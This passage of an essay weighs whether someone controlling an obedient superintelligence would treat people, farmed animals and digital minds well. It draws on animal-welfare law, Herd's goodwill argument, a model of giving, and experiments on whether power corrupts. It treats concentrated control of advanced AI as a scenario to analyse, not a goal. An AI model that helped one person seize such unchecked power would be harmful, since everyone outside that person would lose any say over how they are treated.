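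The history of legislation gives Lecky some support. The British Parliament outlawed cruelty to cattle, horses and sheep in 1822, and every American state now treats some forms of animal cruelty as a felony. The European Union has prohibited barren battery cages for hens since 2012, although it still permits larger cages with perches and nests. Voters approved laws against selling eggs from caged hens in Massachusetts in 2016, with about 78 percent in favor, and in California in 2018, with about 63 percent.

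But legal protection is weakest where the animals are most numerous. Many American cruelty laws exempt customary farming practices, and the US Department of Agriculture does not apply the federal law on humane slaughter to poultry. Mood and colleagues found that 70 to 72 percent of farmed fish have no legal welfare protection at slaughter, and that less than 1 percent have any protection written specifically for fish. Most farmed fish suffocate in air or in icy slurry without being stunned first.

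### Whether concern spreads from one group to the next

Anthis and Paez argue that concern for one outlying group makes people more likely to care about other such groups. If that is right, someone worried about future digital minds could help them by campaigning for chickens now.

Some of the evidence that concern for people and concern for animals go together comes from the lives of reformers. William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign against the slave trade, also helped found the society that became the RSPCA, Britain's best-known animal charity. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill opposed slavery, supported women's equality and took animal suffering seriously. These examples are striking but selected. Most people who opposed slavery went on eating meat, and in 1933 Nazi Germany passed one of the strictest animal protection laws of its time.

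The remaining evidence comes mostly from psychology. Anthis and Paez cite studies in which children and adults who drew a sharp line between humans and animals also tended to show more racial prejudice. Both attitudes are more common in people who score high on social dominance orientation, a general preference for some groups ranking above others. These correlations don't show that changing one attitude would change the other, because someone who dislikes hierarchy might reject both for the same reason.

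A more informative study is an experiment by Costello and Hodson (2010), *Exploring the roots of dehumanization*. Students read a text that stressed how similar animals are to humans, and then showed less prejudice against immigrants. This is evidence of a causal link, at least within a single laboratory session. However, the experiment changed how students saw animals and improved their attitudes towards humans, while the hope that past reforms will help pigs depends on an effect in the opposite direction.

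A rival explanation for the whole pattern may be that people became kinder to everybody because they grew richer. Anthis and Paez counter that the British slave trade was highly profitable in the years before Parliament abolished it in 1807. That is a good reason to think moral campaigns can defeat economic interests, but it is weak evidence about whether the next group benefits. Since 1961, many countries have greatly extended the rights of women, racial minorities and gay people, while the number of land animals slaughtered each year has risen tenfold. If extending those rights helped animals at all, the effect was too weak to stop that rise.

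The moral circle has also shrunk at times. Anthis and Paez note that some societies now care less than they once did about the wishes of dead ancestors, and that some Roman philosophers included all animals in discussions of natural rights while later philosophers left them out. They conclude that the circle people describe in surveys appears to be expanding in some societies, but that the circle implied by people's choices has clearly narrowed because of the number of animals on factory farms.

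### Attitudes, conduct and understanding

That conclusion makes sense only if we distinguish two circles. The circle of attitudes contains the beings a person says or believes matter. The circle of conduct contains those whose interests affect what the person does. A man who gives up meat on his cardiologist's advice spares some pigs without valuing them any more than before, while the mildly kind controller from earlier in this report wishes pigs well but still eats them.

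Psychologists have mostly measured attitudes. Crimston and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, had people sort beings into zones of greater or lesser moral concern. Family and friends typically came first, and human outsiders ranked above the animals that people consider most sentient. Other animals ranked below the natural environment, and villains came last, behind plants. The results predict how willing people are to make sacrifices for others. But the scale combines how much concern respondents think a being deserves with how responsible they feel for it, so a low rank for chickens could mean either that respondents think chickens don't matter or that they don't feel responsible for them.

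In the United States, people's attitudes toward farmed animals differ widely from their behavior. Anthis and Paez report that about 87 percent of adults agree that farmed animals can feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans can, yet the proportion who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5 or 6 percent since 1999. In a 2017 Sentience Institute poll, 75 percent said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals. Only about 1 percent of American farmed animals live outside factory farms, so most of these people must have been mistaken or describing their habits too favorably.

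Many Californians who bought the cheapest eggs also voted to prohibit them, which is not necessarily hypocrisy. Packages often show a green field whatever the farm looks like, and a shopper who buys better eggs pays the full extra cost but barely affects the industry. A law makes everyone pay and changes the whole market, which may be why these shoppers voted for one. Shopping therefore understates people's concern, while surveys overstate it because respondents don't have to pay for what they say they support. Votes are probably a better guide than either, though voters rarely know how much a measure will add to their grocery bills.

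People can also care about an animal without knowing what is good for it. French bulldogs became the most popular breed in the United States in 2022, and many owners adore them, but the flat face that people find endearing makes it hard for many of these dogs to breathe. A similar mistake is possible on a larger scale. The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen remarked that the pig had a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, since without it there would be hardly any pigs. That is true only if the pig's life is worth living, which is doubtful for a sow in a crate too narrow to turn around in. A controller who sincerely wanted to benefit pigs, but accepted Stephen's argument without checking whether their lives were worth living, might fill the planet with them.

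### Two readings of the record

One interpretation of factory farming is that the cruelty is a by-product of cheap food. Hardly anyone wants hens to suffer, but farmers crowd them because it saves money, and they would stop if it didn't. If so, the wealth of a mildly kind controller of advanced technology would solve most of the problem. Another interpretation is that most people give animals almost no weight, whatever they tell pollsters. In that case, the controller might never act.

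A choice between products could help separate these readings if the kinder one cost the same or slightly more. For example, shops might sell pork grown from animal cells, without slaughter, that tasted exactly like ordinary pork, to shoppers who knew how the pigs raised for ordinary pork had lived. Existing farms are weak evidence because, under either reading, people would buy cheap meat from badly treated animals. A switch to a kinder product that was also cheaper would be weak evidence too. Tractors and motor vehicles ended the misery of millions of cart horses, but people would have bought them even if they had cared nothing for horses.

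| Price of the cell-grown pork | If people care but want cheap food | If people give animals almost no weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent lower | Nearly everyone switches | Nearly everyone switches |
| The same | Nearly everyone switches | Habit decides |
| 5 percent higher | Most people switch | Hardly anyone switches |
| Twice as high | Few people switch | Hardly anyone switches |

Only the middle rows are informative. Some shoppers might also refuse cell-grown meat because they find it unnatural, so a fair trial would include pork from well-kept pigs at the same prices.

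No one has run this trial at scale, but a few existing cases come close. Suppose producing an egg without a cage costs two cents more, a realistic figure for the United States. A hen lays about 300 eggs a year, so keeping her out of a cage for a year costs roughly $6. Anyone who understood this and still refused to pay would be valuing a year of a hen's freedom of movement at less than $6, which is very little for someone who believes that hens feel pain much as humans do. But most shoppers never see the choice in these terms, and voters in Massachusetts and California evidently gave hens some weight, since they accepted a cost of this kind when everyone else had to bear it too.

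Evidence that people give weight to the welfare of fish is harder to find. Mood and colleagues report that the settings needed to stun fish humanely by machine have been published only for species that make up 20 to 24 percent of farmed fish. Working out the settings for the most common remaining species would cost almost nothing per animal, because billions of fish are involved. A desire for cheap food explains why a farmer might not buy a stunning machine, but not why so few people have tried to find the right settings for one.

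The first reading also assumes that the incentive will disappear once a substitute arrives. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps during the nineteenth century, but manufacturers later used whale oil to make margarine and soap, and whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century.

Some governments have banned cultivated meat, a promising substitute for conventional meat that is grown from animal cells. Italy banned its production and sale in 2023. Florida became the first American state to do so in May 2024, and by the end of 2025 Alabama, Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska had followed, as had Indiana and Texas with temporary bans. Cultivated meat was barely on sale anywhere and cost far more than conventional meat, so these laws were not a response to large losses by meat producers.

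Supporters of the bans mostly spoke of protecting ranchers, food safety and tradition. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said his state was fighting a global elite that wanted to make people eat meat from a petri dish. The bans are some evidence against the forecast that cruelty will end by itself, because people who profit from a practice can use the law to keep its rivals away. People may also defend a custom after the profit has gone, if it has become part of how they see themselves. The bans are poor evidence that ordinary people are indifferent to animals, because farming interests pushed hard for them and voters had no direct say.

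The record best fits a third reading, in which most people seem to care a little about mammals and birds, enough to support a law that costs them a few dollars a year but not enough to change what they buy. They seem to care hardly at all about fish. How much good this concern would do depends on how inexpensive it becomes to treat animals well and on whether anybody brings the animals to the attention of whoever controls the technology.

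### Beings that cannot protest

Enslaved people and women took part in their own liberation, which animals cannot do. This weakens the comparison optimists often make when they cite the end of legal slavery and women's suffrage as reasons to expect similar progress for animals. Enslaved people in Haiti defeated the French army. A great revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831 helped persuade the British Parliament that slavery had become dangerous to maintain, and Parliament passed the abolition act less than two years later. Suffragettes smashed windows and went on hunger strike. Both pressure and sympathy contributed to these victories, and historians have great difficulty separating the two.

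Protest also conveys information. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved as a boy, described the slave ships in a book that sold widely in Britain, and its readers could no longer easily suppose that Africans didn't mind how they were treated. People can hear a hen's distress too, but it takes a specialist to tell whether she minds the wire floor more than the lack of a nest. Once members of an excluded group can vote, they can also defend what they have won. Hens can't, so if California repealed its law on cages, people would have to campaign on their behalf to restore it.

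British abolition is still the best evidence for the optimists. Few of the Britons who signed petitions against the slave trade had anything to gain from ending it. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimated that the campaign to suppress the Atlantic trade cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income each year for about sixty years. Comfortable people can evidently make large sacrifices for distant strangers. But those strangers were human and, unlike animals, could tell their own story, as some did in London.

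Young children are a closer comparison, because they also cannot organise on their own behalf. Reformers got children out of mines and mills, which shows that a group can gain protection without fighting for it. But every reformer had once been a child, and many had children of their own, which probably made it easier for them to identify with children than it is for people to identify with hens.

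People could soon live under a controller whose machines obey him. Unlike pigs, they could still describe their suffering, but strikes and revolts would no longer force him to listen. Their history of successful protest would then be a poor guide to their prospects, and the history of farmed animals might be a better one.

Even people who advocate for animals overlook some of them. Until 2024, Faunalytics, a research organization for the animal movement, left ducks out of its slaughter totals. When its staff added them, they found that people kill more ducks each year than sheep, pigs and cows combined.

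## Whether goodwill is enough when helping others costs little

Most people care a little about strangers and farm animals but seldom pay much to help them. If advanced technology made helping almost free, that small amount of concern might be enough. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* and the debate around it, Herd bases much of his optimism on this thought. His argument has three premises:

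1. Most people bear others more goodwill than ill will.
2. An obedient superintelligence would let its controller help everyone else at almost no cost.
3. Someone who wishes others well, even slightly, will help them when helping costs almost nothing.

Herd concludes that most people who controlled such a machine would produce a good world for animals and sentient AIs as well as humans. The controller would only have to tell the AI to make life better for others, in as much or as little detail as he liked, and wouldn't need to become wiser or kinder himself. Herd also believes that secure power improves people, but this argument doesn't depend on that.

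The first premise rests on Herd's guess, based on his reading about sociopathy and similar conditions, that less than 1 percent of people feel more sadism than empathy towards most sentient beings. He thinks such people are more common among the powerful, so he doesn't regard his argument as a reason to build obedient superintelligence. The second premise holds only if the controller has no serious rivals, because someone fighting for survival can't easily spare resources for strangers. The third premise is close to a definition of goodwill.

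### Cruelty that paid

Herd argues from history that people have mostly been cruel to gain wealth or security. Americans wiped out Native American peoples to take their land. Many of the worst monarchs knew that if they lost power, their enemies might torture them and their families. Herd also argues that bad management has killed far more people under dictatorships than malice has, though he admits that the comparison depends on how one counts deaths that rulers foresaw and accepted. In one of his examples, a Soviet party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev that his region would triple its meat production, and the region slaughtered so many animals that it crippled production in later years. A controller with a superintelligence would not need to take other people's land, would have no reason to fear rivals and would not be fooled by such a promise.

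Herd's most detailed example is the last period of Russian serfdom, when nobles lived off the forced labour and payments of peasants bound to their estates. In his account, the nobles were usually selfish but rarely sadistic, and some of the worst abuses happened when a noble facing ruin demanded more from his serfs to save his own family. Most nobles would have lost a little comfort by demanding less. Herd concludes that they gave their serfs' welfare a little weight rather than none.

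A noble who cared slightly and one who didn't care at all might have behaved the same way, so we can't infer from their conduct which kind they were. Herd says everything he knows about the period comes from asking two AI models, Fable and Sol. His account is better read as an illustration than as historical research.

The richest nobles are a better test, since they could most easily afford to be generous. Count Nikolai Sheremetev owned about 200,000 serfs at the end of the eighteenth century. He fell in love with one of them, the opera singer Praskovia Kovalyova, then freed and married her. He also paid for a large hospital for Moscow's poor. But he kept nearly all his other serfs, and his son inherited them. Freeing everyone would have destroyed his fortune, because the serfs were a large part of it, but he could have freed 10,000 and still kept about 95% of them.

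A reader of Herd's essay objected that hurting people for a small profit or pleasure is what it means to be evil. Herd replied that hurting people no longer brings a profit once one controller's AI can outproduce everyone else, which seems right. He added that it is then enough for the controller to have more empathy than sadism.

Pleasure is harder to dismiss because some pleasures depend on other people's submission. A ruler might want lovers who cannot refuse him or subjects who kneel, and manufactured goods would not satisfy that wish. Herd thinks sexual exploitation of serfs was probably common, but argues that a ruler who isn't very sadistic would prefer lovers who like and respect him. He also lists a desire for adulation among the risks, but considers some enforced flattery a minor flaw in an otherwise excellent world. That may be true of a weekly festival in the ruler's honour, but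 it is much less plausible for people who cannot refuse to be his lovers.

### A model of giving

A simple economic model makes the argument more exact. Suppose the controller has wealth W, spends c on himself and gives away the rest, which is W − c. He chooses c to make this total as large as possible:

ln(c) + b(W − c)

The first part is his satisfaction from his own spending. It is logarithmic, so each doubling of his spending adds the same amount, and his second million dollars matters less to him than his first. The second part is his satisfaction from giving. The number b is his goodwill, or how much he values each dollar that goes to others, and it stays the same however much he has already given.

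If he already spends c dollars on himself, spending another dollar on himself is worth 1/c to him, while giving it away is worth b. He therefore spends on himself until c reaches 1/b, where the two values are equal, and gives away the rest. If b is one millionth, he keeps at most $1 million.

This goodwill is weak. A man with the same b but only $50,000 would value a dollar for himself 20 times as much as a dollar for others, so he would give nothing. But his behaviour would change completely as he got richer.

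| Wealth | Amount he keeps | Share he gives away |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | 0 |
| $1 million | $1 million | 0 |
| $2 million | $1 million | 50 percent |
| $1 billion | $1 million | 99.9 percent |
| $100 trillion | $1 million | 99.999999 percent |

The sum in the last row is roughly what the world produces in a year. If his goodwill were a thousand times weaker, he would keep $1 billion of it and still give away 99.999 percent. For someone that rich, the strength of his goodwill hardly matters as long as he has some. This is the strongest argument for Herd's view, and it explains how people who give almost nothing today could become extremely generous without changing their values.

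### Changing one assumption at a time

The model assumes that the controller grows tired of spending on himself but never of giving. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* series, accepts that very rich people will spend most of their money on whatever they tire of most slowly, but points out that this need not be altruism. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000. He might also want ever more happy copies of himself, or want to collect galaxies.

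Suppose that, in addition to his ordinary pleasures, he values each dollar spent on such a project at two millionths. A dollar kept is then always worth more to him than a dollar given, so he gives nothing, however rich he becomes. If he valued each dollar spent on the project at only half a millionth, he would spend nothing on it, keep $1 million for his ordinary pleasures and give away the rest. A small difference in what he wants could therefore determine what happens to almost all the world's resources.

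Now suppose he has ordinary wants and cares about people, but b is zero for animals. However wealthy he is, he spends nothing on them. In this model, the same would be true if he cared about animals nine-tenths as much as people, because a dollar spent on people would always please him more. In reality, people who already had everything would become harder to help, so with enough wealth he would eventually spend something on animals if he cared about them even slightly, but not if his concern were zero. This is a serious problem for fish, since there is so little evidence that people care about them at all.

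The most dangerous change is to make b negative for an enemy, because great wealth makes harming others affordable as well as helping them. If the controller values each dollar spent on harming the enemy at one millionth, and otherwise spends money only on his own comfort, the earlier arithmetic applies to harm instead of help. With $1 million he spends nothing on harming the enemy, but with $1 billion he spends $999 million on it.

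Herd grants that people may hold grudges against particular people or kinds of minds, but he thinks the average would still be very good. He also doubts that many people could hold a grudge for centuries. Even if he is right about the average, some lives could still be terrible. Suppose 8 billion people had lives worth +10 each, while 10 million members of a hated minority had lives worth −1,000 each. The total would be 70 billion, so someone who only adds up welfare could count this as a good world, but anyone most concerned with preventing severe suffering would call it a catastrophe.

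People may also get less satisfaction from giving the more they give. The mildly kind controller gave about 1 percent of his income before he came to power and may have felt that this was his fair share. If his satisfaction from giving diminishes in the same way as his satisfaction from spending, he will give the same proportion at every level of wealth. That would still transform the lives of the very poor, but he would use the other 99 percent as he pleased, and the world would be very different from the one in the bottom row of the table.

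### What billionaires give now

We can roughly test these versions of the model by looking at people who are already very rich. Forethought puts the total wealth of the world's billionaires at around $16 trillion. A 5 percent return after inflation would give them an income of about $800 billion a year. They give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6 percent of that income, although most of them would hardly notice spending more on themselves.

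This is far from the 99.9 percent in the table, but it is weak evidence, as Forethought acknowledges. The income figure is an assumption, and some billionaires intend to give most of their money away later or when they die. Many also hold on to their shares to keep control of a company. A controller with no rivals wouldn't have that reason to keep his wealth.

Another difficulty in using the figure against Herd is that billionaires might not be rich enough for their goodwill to outweigh their self-interest. If b were one ten-billionth, someone with $5 billion would give nothing, but someone with $100 trillion would keep $10 billion and give away 99.99 percent. This could be true however little people with $5 billion give.

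The way giving changes with wealth is more informative. If goodwill never diminishes, the share that people give should rise steeply once they pass some level of wealth. Forethought reports very little correlation between wealth and the share of spending that goes to charity, and says the correlation might even be negative within rich countries. This fits much better with the idea that people tire of giving. It suggests that a typical controller would give away a large dollar amount but keep most of the world's resources for his own purposes.

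Cousin_it, Herd's opponent in the debate, argues that if people were good enough by nature, there wouldn't be so much easily preventable homelessness. Herd replies that if resources stayed scarce, he too would expect leaders to take most of them, but that in a world of abundance even the small share they left would be enormous. The arithmetic supports him for poor humans, because 6 percent of what the world produces today would be far more than enough to double the incomes of the very poor. But this doesn't show that any of the money would go to them, because the figures on billionaires' giving count a gift to an opera house the same as a gift to a famine relief fund.

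### Goodwill at a distance

The count who married a serf and kept 200,000 others shows how easily affection for one person can exist alongside neglect of many. Cousin_it makes a similar point about Leopold II, who treated Belgians well while his regime brutalised the Congolese. Herd attributes the difference to profit from rubber, but the profit would have been just as real if the victims had been Belgian. Leopold was evidently less willing to treat Belgians that way, or less able to, since Belgium had a parliament and the Congo did not.

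Ordinary kindness may depend on such limits more than we realise. *AI centralization and the One Ring* suggests that society steers people towards the common good because they have broadly similar power and influence and depend on one another. A man who is pleasant to his neighbours may be kind by nature, or he may need them to be pleasant in return. We rarely find out which, but we would if he controlled advanced technology and no longer needed anyone. If he had been kind partly because he needed others, he would then have less goodwill than Herd's first premise assumes.

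Herd's best reply is that the controller wouldn't have to care much about people he never met. Today, a donor who wants to help distant strangers has to learn about their problems, choose a charity and keep paying. With a superintelligence, the controller could help all of them with a single instruction. Someone who would never have got around to donating might still give that instruction.

However, much would depend on how the controller phrased his instruction. Herd usually describes him asking the AI to make life better for people. An obedient AI that took those words literally would have no reason to change how farmers treat pigs. If the controller asked it to carry out his wishes in general, it might notice that he dislikes cruelty, but also that he has eaten pork all his life without objecting. Herd's conclusion about animals and sentient AIs requires the controller's goodwill to extend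 to them and to be strong enough that he thinks of them.

Indifference would leave any existing practice in place unless something else ended it. Better ways of producing meat might well end factory farming. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* argues that the most efficient way to produce meat is unlikely to involve a suffering animal, just as the best design for a chair is unlikely to be one that can suffer. If that is right, factory farming could end without anybody caring about pigs. But this would be luck, and it would not help animals that suffer for other reasons. Nor would it help digital minds if the most efficient way to do some job involved a mind that suffers.

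Herd considers it one of the main dangers that a basically good ruler might fail to recognise sentient AIs as moral patients and never correct the mistake. He is somewhat reassured that the ruler, unlike slaveholders and factory farmers, would not profit from the mistake. But people can also remain mistaken because nothing prompts them to think again. Forethought notes that designers could create digital minds that never complain, and a ruler served by such minds would have little reason to ask whether he was wronging them.

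### Projects that use everything

Most personal luxuries would hardly affect anyone else in a world of abundance. A palace, a fleet of yachts and a private island would use a tiny part of what machines could produce. Herd asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy alone. If the answer is none or one, plenty would be left for everyone else.

The difficulty comes from people who want vast resources for their own sake. *The value of moral diversity* calls such people rivals, because they want to use distant galaxies that altruists would put to better use. The same conflict could arise within one person. The controller might sincerely wish everyone well but also want to build the largest possible monument to his dead wife, and he couldn't use the stars that went into the monument for anybody's benefit.

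Even then, he could protect the people already alive while giving up very little. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a controller who wanted the Sun's energy for his monument could leave us our daylight and still have almost all of it. In the version of the model with an endless project, he would refuse us even that if he valued the project more per dollar than protecting us. But few people are so single-minded, and most also believe that killing is wrong whatever they would gain from it, a rule the model does not include. Existing humans therefore seem more likely to survive than the model alone suggests.

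Animals have less protection, because few people follow any such rule about them. A controller who would never kill a human for his monument might clear a forest for it without checking what lived there. He would also have no obvious reason to set aside resources for happy beings who did not yet exist, so the main loss from his project might be good lives that never began. For a utilitarian who counts possible lives, that could be most of the value of the future.

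### Knowing what is good for others

A controller with goodwill wants others to do well but may be wrong about what that involves. Forethought distinguishes two ways of wanting to do good. Alice may want to help the poor and believe that this is the best thing to do. If she discovered that something else would do more good, she might switch, or she might carry on because helping the poor was what she had wanted all along. Forethought thinks people today are mostly like the Alice who carries on. They want more of the things they like, and they show little sign of believing that they might be badly wrong about morality.

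A well-meaning controller of advanced technology could do great harm with a clear conscience. Cousin_it gives the example of a ruler who subjects gay people to conversion therapy because he believes, from his ideology or religion, that it will help them. Such a ruler isn't indifferent to gay people and may not hate them, and greater goodwill would only make him try harder to convert them.

Herd relies on the AI being an honest adviser. The controller would hear critics call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and Herd thinks he would almost certainly ask the AI whether they had a point. Herd also expects basically good people to allow free speech and thought, since controlling what others think seems obviously evil to him. Forethought is less hopeful about advice. It observes that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, then ask them how to implement it rather than whether it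 is mistaken. A controller could use a superintelligence in the same way. Even if it told him truthfully that conversion therapy makes people miserable, he might consider the misery worthwhile if he thought their souls were at stake.

Better technology could also make it harder to say what helping someone means. At present, people who disagree about what makes a life go well can usually agree to cure a disease, because health is useful for almost anything a person might want. Forethought argues that this agreement will weaken as technology allows people to pursue narrower goals. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might be an unchanging state of bliss in which the person had hardly any wishes. Someone who thinks wellbeing means getting what you want would consider that life nearly empty. If those controlling the technology ordered it to make everyone as happy as possible, they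 would be choosing bliss over the other view, perhaps without noticing the disagreement.

He could avoid much of this by giving people money and the freedom to make their own decisions. This works well for adult humans, who usually know more about their own lives than any ruler does, and it requires little of him beyond restraint. A hen can't spend money, though, so someone would have to find out what she wants and care enough to provide it.

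## Whether power corrupts people or attracts the wrong ones

The mildly kind controller discussed so far has stayed mildly kind. The English historian Lord Acton would have expected him to get worse. Acton wrote in 1887 to Mandell Creighton, a clergyman whose history of the papacy he thought far too gentle with the popes, that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." He added that great men are almost always bad men.

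Rulers could turn out badly for several reasons. Power might change a person's character, or it might reveal a character they previously had to hide. The contest for power might reward ruthlessness, so that decent people lose or learn to be ruthless. Or bad people might want power more than others and try harder to get it.

Any of these would explain why history has had so many bad rulers, but they have different implications. If a lottery picked the controller, ruthless contests and bad candidates would no longer be a concern, because the winner wouldn't have fought for the position or even wanted it. But the winner might still become cruel if power changes character, and if power only reveals character, the outcome would depend entirely on whom the lottery picked.

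The idea that power reveals character appears in a famous saying that to test a man's character, you should give him power. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* attributes the saying to Abraham Lincoln, but it probably comes from a tribute to Lincoln by the orator Robert Ingersoll, who admired him for holding almost absolute power and abusing it only on the side of mercy.

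### Power handed out at random

Some psychologists give power to randomly chosen volunteers, as a lottery would. Their experiments can show how power affects the people who get it, but not who seeks power or who wins it.

In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), David Kipnis asked 28 business students to supervise workers from a distance. Half the students could raise or cut pay and transfer workers, while the other half could only persuade. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that students with these powers relied on persuasion in only 32 of their 198 attempts to influence workers. They also gave their workers lower ratings, and only 35 percent of them wanted to meet a worker for coffee, compared with 79 percent of the students without powers. Each group had only 14 students, so this gap amounts to about six people.

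MacLellan, an undergraduate at the time, could not find a published replication of Kipnis's study, even after writing to leading researchers. In his own small pilot, supervisors with powers used them in one of 16 attempts and seemed to rate their workers much as other supervisors did. The pilot is too small to refute Kipnis's findings, but Kipnis's sample was also too small to settle much.

In a larger study, reported by CU Boulder (2013), researchers randomly gave about 300 psychology students more or less power, for example as manager or assistant in a mock hiring task. More power led to more dehumanization, or seeing other people as less than fully human. But students told to act as managers may simply behave as they think managers do. *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2014) raises this problem about much of the research and notes that the effects of power are not always bad.

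Many experiments asked volunteers to remember having power instead of giving them any, in the hope that the memory would have similar effects. In the best-known example, *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky et al., 2006), people drew a capital E on their own foreheads. Those who had recalled having power more often drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. Galinsky and colleagues took this as a sign that power makes people less inclined to consider another person's point of view.

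The result has not held up well. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one attempt to replicate *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, by a large collaboration called Many Labs 3, and records it as a failure. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) tried again with American and British participants and found an overall odds ratio of 0.85 (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33). A ratio of 1 would mean that power had no effect, so their data are compatible with a modest effect in either direction or none.

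Research on "power posing" had similar problems. In a replication, people who adopted expansive postures said they felt more powerful but took no more risks than other participants, according to SPSP, a society of social psychologists. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* also warns about papers connected with Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who invented much of his data.

### Leaders dividing real money

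Experiments with real money are more convincing. For *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues recruited 478 students in Switzerland and made 162 of them leaders at random. Each leader had one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default the leader received 220 points and each follower 190, which the experimenters later exchanged for money. Leaders could instead give up 10 points to give each follower 20 more, or take an extra 50 points, which cost their followers 60 in total. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost their followers 180.

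In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later repeated the game with different students and analyzed the choices of 149 leaders. The table shows how many leaders took extra money at their followers' expense. The figures from Bendahan and colleagues are probabilities predicted by their statistical model, and those from Giurge and colleagues are simple percentages.

| Power given to the leader | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
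|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39 percent | 24 percent |
| Three followers, three options | 61 percent | 26 percent |
| One follower, four options | 59 percent | 53 percent |
| Three followers, four options | 78 percent | 47 percent |

The extra option made leaders more selfish in both experiments. Having more followers made them more selfish only in the first.

Neither result clearly shows that power changed anyone. The fourth option tripled the amount a leader could take, so a student who refused 50 points but accepted 150 may have had the same character all along and faced a bigger temptation. When a leader had three followers, they shared the same 60-point loss, so each lost only 20, which some leaders may have found easier to excuse. Giurge and colleagues did find that leaders with more followers gave less weight to moral principles when reasoning about unrelated dilemmas.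 This is closer to a change in character, though it lasted at most one laboratory session.

A second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues comes closer to Acton's claim. Before anyone knew who would lead, participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 percent chose the selfish option. The leaders then made 15 decisions, and some gained power twice along the way. Those who had scored high on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but honesty didn't keep them from becoming corrupt as their power grew. The most corrupt leaders had both a great deal of power and high testosterone. Mead (2018) investigated whether power might corrupt through narcissism, by inflating people's sense of entitlement, especially in people with high testosterone.

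Other studies suggest that power strengthens the traits people already have. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, measured volunteers' "moral identity", or how important being a moral person was to their view of themselves. Each volunteer could then take up to 10 points from a shared pot. Those who had just recalled an ordinary day took about 6.5, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had recalled having power, people with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and people with a strong one took about 5.5. If that is right, power would make people who care most about being moral more generous. But the experiment relied on memories of power, so its results need the same caution as those from the drawing of the letter E.

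What people think their power is for may matter too. *When Power Does Not Corrupt* (Overbeck and Park, 2001) reports that when students exchanged emails in a role play, the more powerful ones were better at telling their subordinates apart. This advantage shrank when the task made them feel responsible towards the organization. A controller who sees himself as the guardian of a nation or a species might therefore pay less attention to individuals than one who feels responsible for each of them.

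Giurge and colleagues cite an experiment by Handgraaf and others (2008) in which people with more power over a partner kept more money for themselves, but this effect was weaker when the partner was completely powerless. Perhaps people feel responsible for someone who is totally helpless. That would be encouraging for people who live under an all-powerful controller, but farmed hens are also totally helpless, and people still treat them badly.

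Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and involved students. Foulk and colleagues instead followed 108 managers at work for ten working days, and on half of those days gave them an exercise designed to make them feel powerful. The findings largely supported Acton's view. On days when managers felt powerful, they treated their colleagues worse, and also felt that their colleagues treated them worse. If power makes people quicker to notice slights, a ruler may feel more insulted even as his position becomes more secure.

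### How many supporters a ruler needs

Some political scientists explain how rulers behave with hardly any reference to character. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues begin with the "winning coalition", the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in office. The ruler chooses this coalition from the "selectorate", a larger group of everyone with some say in who rules.

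Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on keeping his supporters happy. If he needs only 1,000 generals and officials, he can give each of them $1 million. If he needs 10 million voters, the same money comes to $100 each, so he will do better to spend it on schools, roads and clean water that benefit everyone. A democratic leader can therefore be as selfish as a dictator and still govern better. When a ruler needs only a few supporters and can draw them from a large pool, those supporters also have a strong reason to stay loyal, because a new ruler could easily replace them.

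Leopold II is an unusually good test because his temperament was the same in Belgium and the Congo, yet he treated Belgians much better than the Congolese. In Belgium he needed the cooperation of a parliament and an electorate, while in the Congo he needed only a small force of officers and agents who could make the population supply rubber.

The statistical evidence for selectorate theory is more disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of its main results disappear when you properly adjust for how democratic a country is in other respects. The theory's originators replied with new tests. Even if the size of the coalition matters less than they believe, it seems clear that accountability restrains people who aren't especially virtuous.

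Character matters more when accountability is weak. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth often changed after an autocrat died, for better or worse, but they found no such pattern for democratic leaders. Growth is a poor measure of kindness, but the result fits the idea that a ruler's personal qualities affect a country more when their power is unchecked.

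A controller whose guards and workers were machines would need no coalition to stay in power. Selectorate theory predicts almost nothing about how he would behave, except that nobody could make him behave differently. Oil revenue already gives some rulers part of this independence, because they can pay their guards without relying much on their subjects. Equatorial Guinea's ruling family became extremely rich after companies found oil there in the 1990s, while much of the population stayed poor. Qatar's rulers have given their citizens free healthcare and well-paid public jobs, but the migrant workers who make up most of the population have fared much worse. Such independence has led to generosity in some cases and neglect in others, sometimes under the same government.

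### Who ends up in control

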